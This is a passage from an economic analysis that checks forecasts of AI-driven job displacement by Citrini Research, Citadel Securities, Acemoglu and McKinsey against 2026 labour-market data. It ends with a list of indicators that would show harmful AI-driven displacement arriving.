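By the earlier rule of thumb, AI that did more than half of all paid work would raise productivity by at least 14%. If AI caused all productivity growth above 1.5% a year, a 14% gain would take about fifteen years at the economy's 2.4% growth rate. Productivity at non-financial corporations grew faster, by 5.0% over the year. If the whole economy matched that rate, the same gain would take about four years. But manufacturing productivity fell slightly, and the corporate figure for the latest quarter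 is a first estimate.

### Citrini and Citadel against the record

Citrini Research's scenario included specific figures for autumn 2026. They show how fast AI would have to spread for the rest of the scenario to happen on time, but they are not forecasts.

| Citrini's autumn of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Nasdaq passes 30,000 | The Nasdaq Composite peaked at about 27,600 in October and was 12% lower by 5 November |
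| Job openings fall below 5.5 million | 7.7 million in October |
| About 1.7 unemployed people for each opening | About 0.9 |
| White-collar openings collapse | Openings in finance and professional services rose by 270,000 in October |
| Productivity grows at rates last seen in the 1950s | 2.4% over the year |
| Real wages fall | Hourly earnings rose by 3.0% and prices by about 3.7% |
| Labour share on its way from 56% in 2024 to 46% in mid-2028 | 52.7% |

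The scenario was badly wrong about job openings, which matter most to it because they should fall before spending does. It was closer on wages, though probably for the wrong reason. Its figure for shares may refer to the Nasdaq-100, a narrower index with higher values, in which case the table compares it with the wrong index.

The labour share comes closest to matching the scenario. If the scenario's fall from 56% to 46% were steady, the share would have reached just under 51% by the third quarter of 2026. The actual fall has been about three-fifths as fast. But the scenario's mass layoffs have not happened, which makes it more likely that something other than mass replacement lowered the share. Without those layoffs, the data also cannot show whether mass layoffs would cause a slump.

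In February 2026, Citadel Securities chose indicators to show that AI was not about to displace workers, and it was right about jobs. Unemployment was 4.28% then and is lower now. Job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year, and job openings in the autumn suggest that demand for office workers has not collapsed since. Data centre building was creating construction jobs, and construction firms were still adding workers in November.

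Another of Citadel's indicators has held up less well. Citadel took the stable share of adults who use AI at work every day as a sign of slow adoption, but someone who asks a chatbot one question a day and someone who runs twenty agents all day both count as one daily user. The rapid growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue suggests that businesses were using far more AI, regardless of how many people were using it.

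### Forecasts of how fast AI will replace people

Acemoglu still expects AI to replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years, and he originally forecast that it would add about 1.5% to GDP over that time. In the essay that Huxiu translated, he argues that replacing a whole job requires solving every difficulty in it. His example is speech recognition. In 1997 he began using a program that got about 95% of words right, and he expected rapid progress. Its maker was sold to a company that soon went bankrupt, and later owners turned to business customers. He says dictation on a personal computer is only slightly better today than in 2000.

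The example shows that good technology can go to waste, but one firm's misfortune is a weak precedent for an industry in which several rich companies compete. Acemoglu's GDP forecast, which amounts to about 0.15% a year, also looks low. AI is already matching that pace if it caused even a sixth of the recent productivity growth in excess of 1.5%.

The consultancy McKinsey expects somewhat more disruption. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans in shrinking occupations, roughly 7% of jobs, may have to change jobs within a decade. Their range is 6 million to 16 million, or 4% to 10%. They think the economy could create more jobs than it loses, but that only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Most of the shrinking jobs are badly paid ones in offices, shops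 and transport, whereas in Citrini's scenario well-paid professionals lose their jobs first.

Forecasts this modest deserve some suspicion, because most people have underestimated AI. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that the public and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

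Forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI can do and earn, which is mostly what Todd's scores cover, but to overestimate its effect on jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but hospitals now need more of them than they did then. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and has since softened that warning. A forecast of 5% depends on the gap between AI's abilities and its effect on jobs lasting, as it did with electricity, but the gap may close quickly once AI can handle the steps that still need people.

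### What would show harmful success arriving

No single figure would settle it, but five together would be hard to explain any other way:

- Output per hour grows by 4% or more a year for at least two years. At that rate the economy would gain the 14% in about five years. The latest figure is 2.4%.
- The labour share keeps falling by a point or more a year after oil prices have come down. It is falling that fast now, but oil is still expensive.
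- The typical worker's real pay falls while productivity rises. Average pay is less useful, because large raises for a few people can hide losses for most.
- Experienced workers in exposed occupations start losing jobs or taking pay cuts, and young people shut out of those occupations stop finding other work. So far the clearest losses are among the young.
- Fewer displaced workers find new jobs even though companies are growing. The figure to compare with is January 2026's 66.1%.

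If productivity surged and typical pay rose with it, AI would be succeeding without the harm. If pay and the labour share fell while productivity growth stayed near 2%, so-so automation or market power would be the more likely explanation. If AI investment collapsed and employers later resumed hiring in occupations exposed to AI, it would look like AI had failed.

Some of these data will arrive late because the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys displaced workers only every two years. After January 2026, the next results will describe January 2028. Payroll records like ADP's are available every month, so they would probably be the first to show whether the losses had spread from 23-year-olds to their managers.
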